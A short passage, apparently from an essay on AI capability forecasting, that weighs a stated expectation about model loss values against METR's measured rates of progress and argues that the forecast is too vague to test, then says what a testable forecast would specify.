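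Pachocki's expectation about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is different because he stated it in advance. A loss of 0.76 would fall into that range in about five or six months at the rate METR measured after February 2026, or in roughly three years at the earlier rate. But the expectation is too vague to test properly. Almost any impressive result could count as a "transformative capability", and reinforcement learning might produce it without lower loss contributing. A useful forecast would specify a task, the score a model should reach on it at a given loss, and the kind of later training the model will have had.
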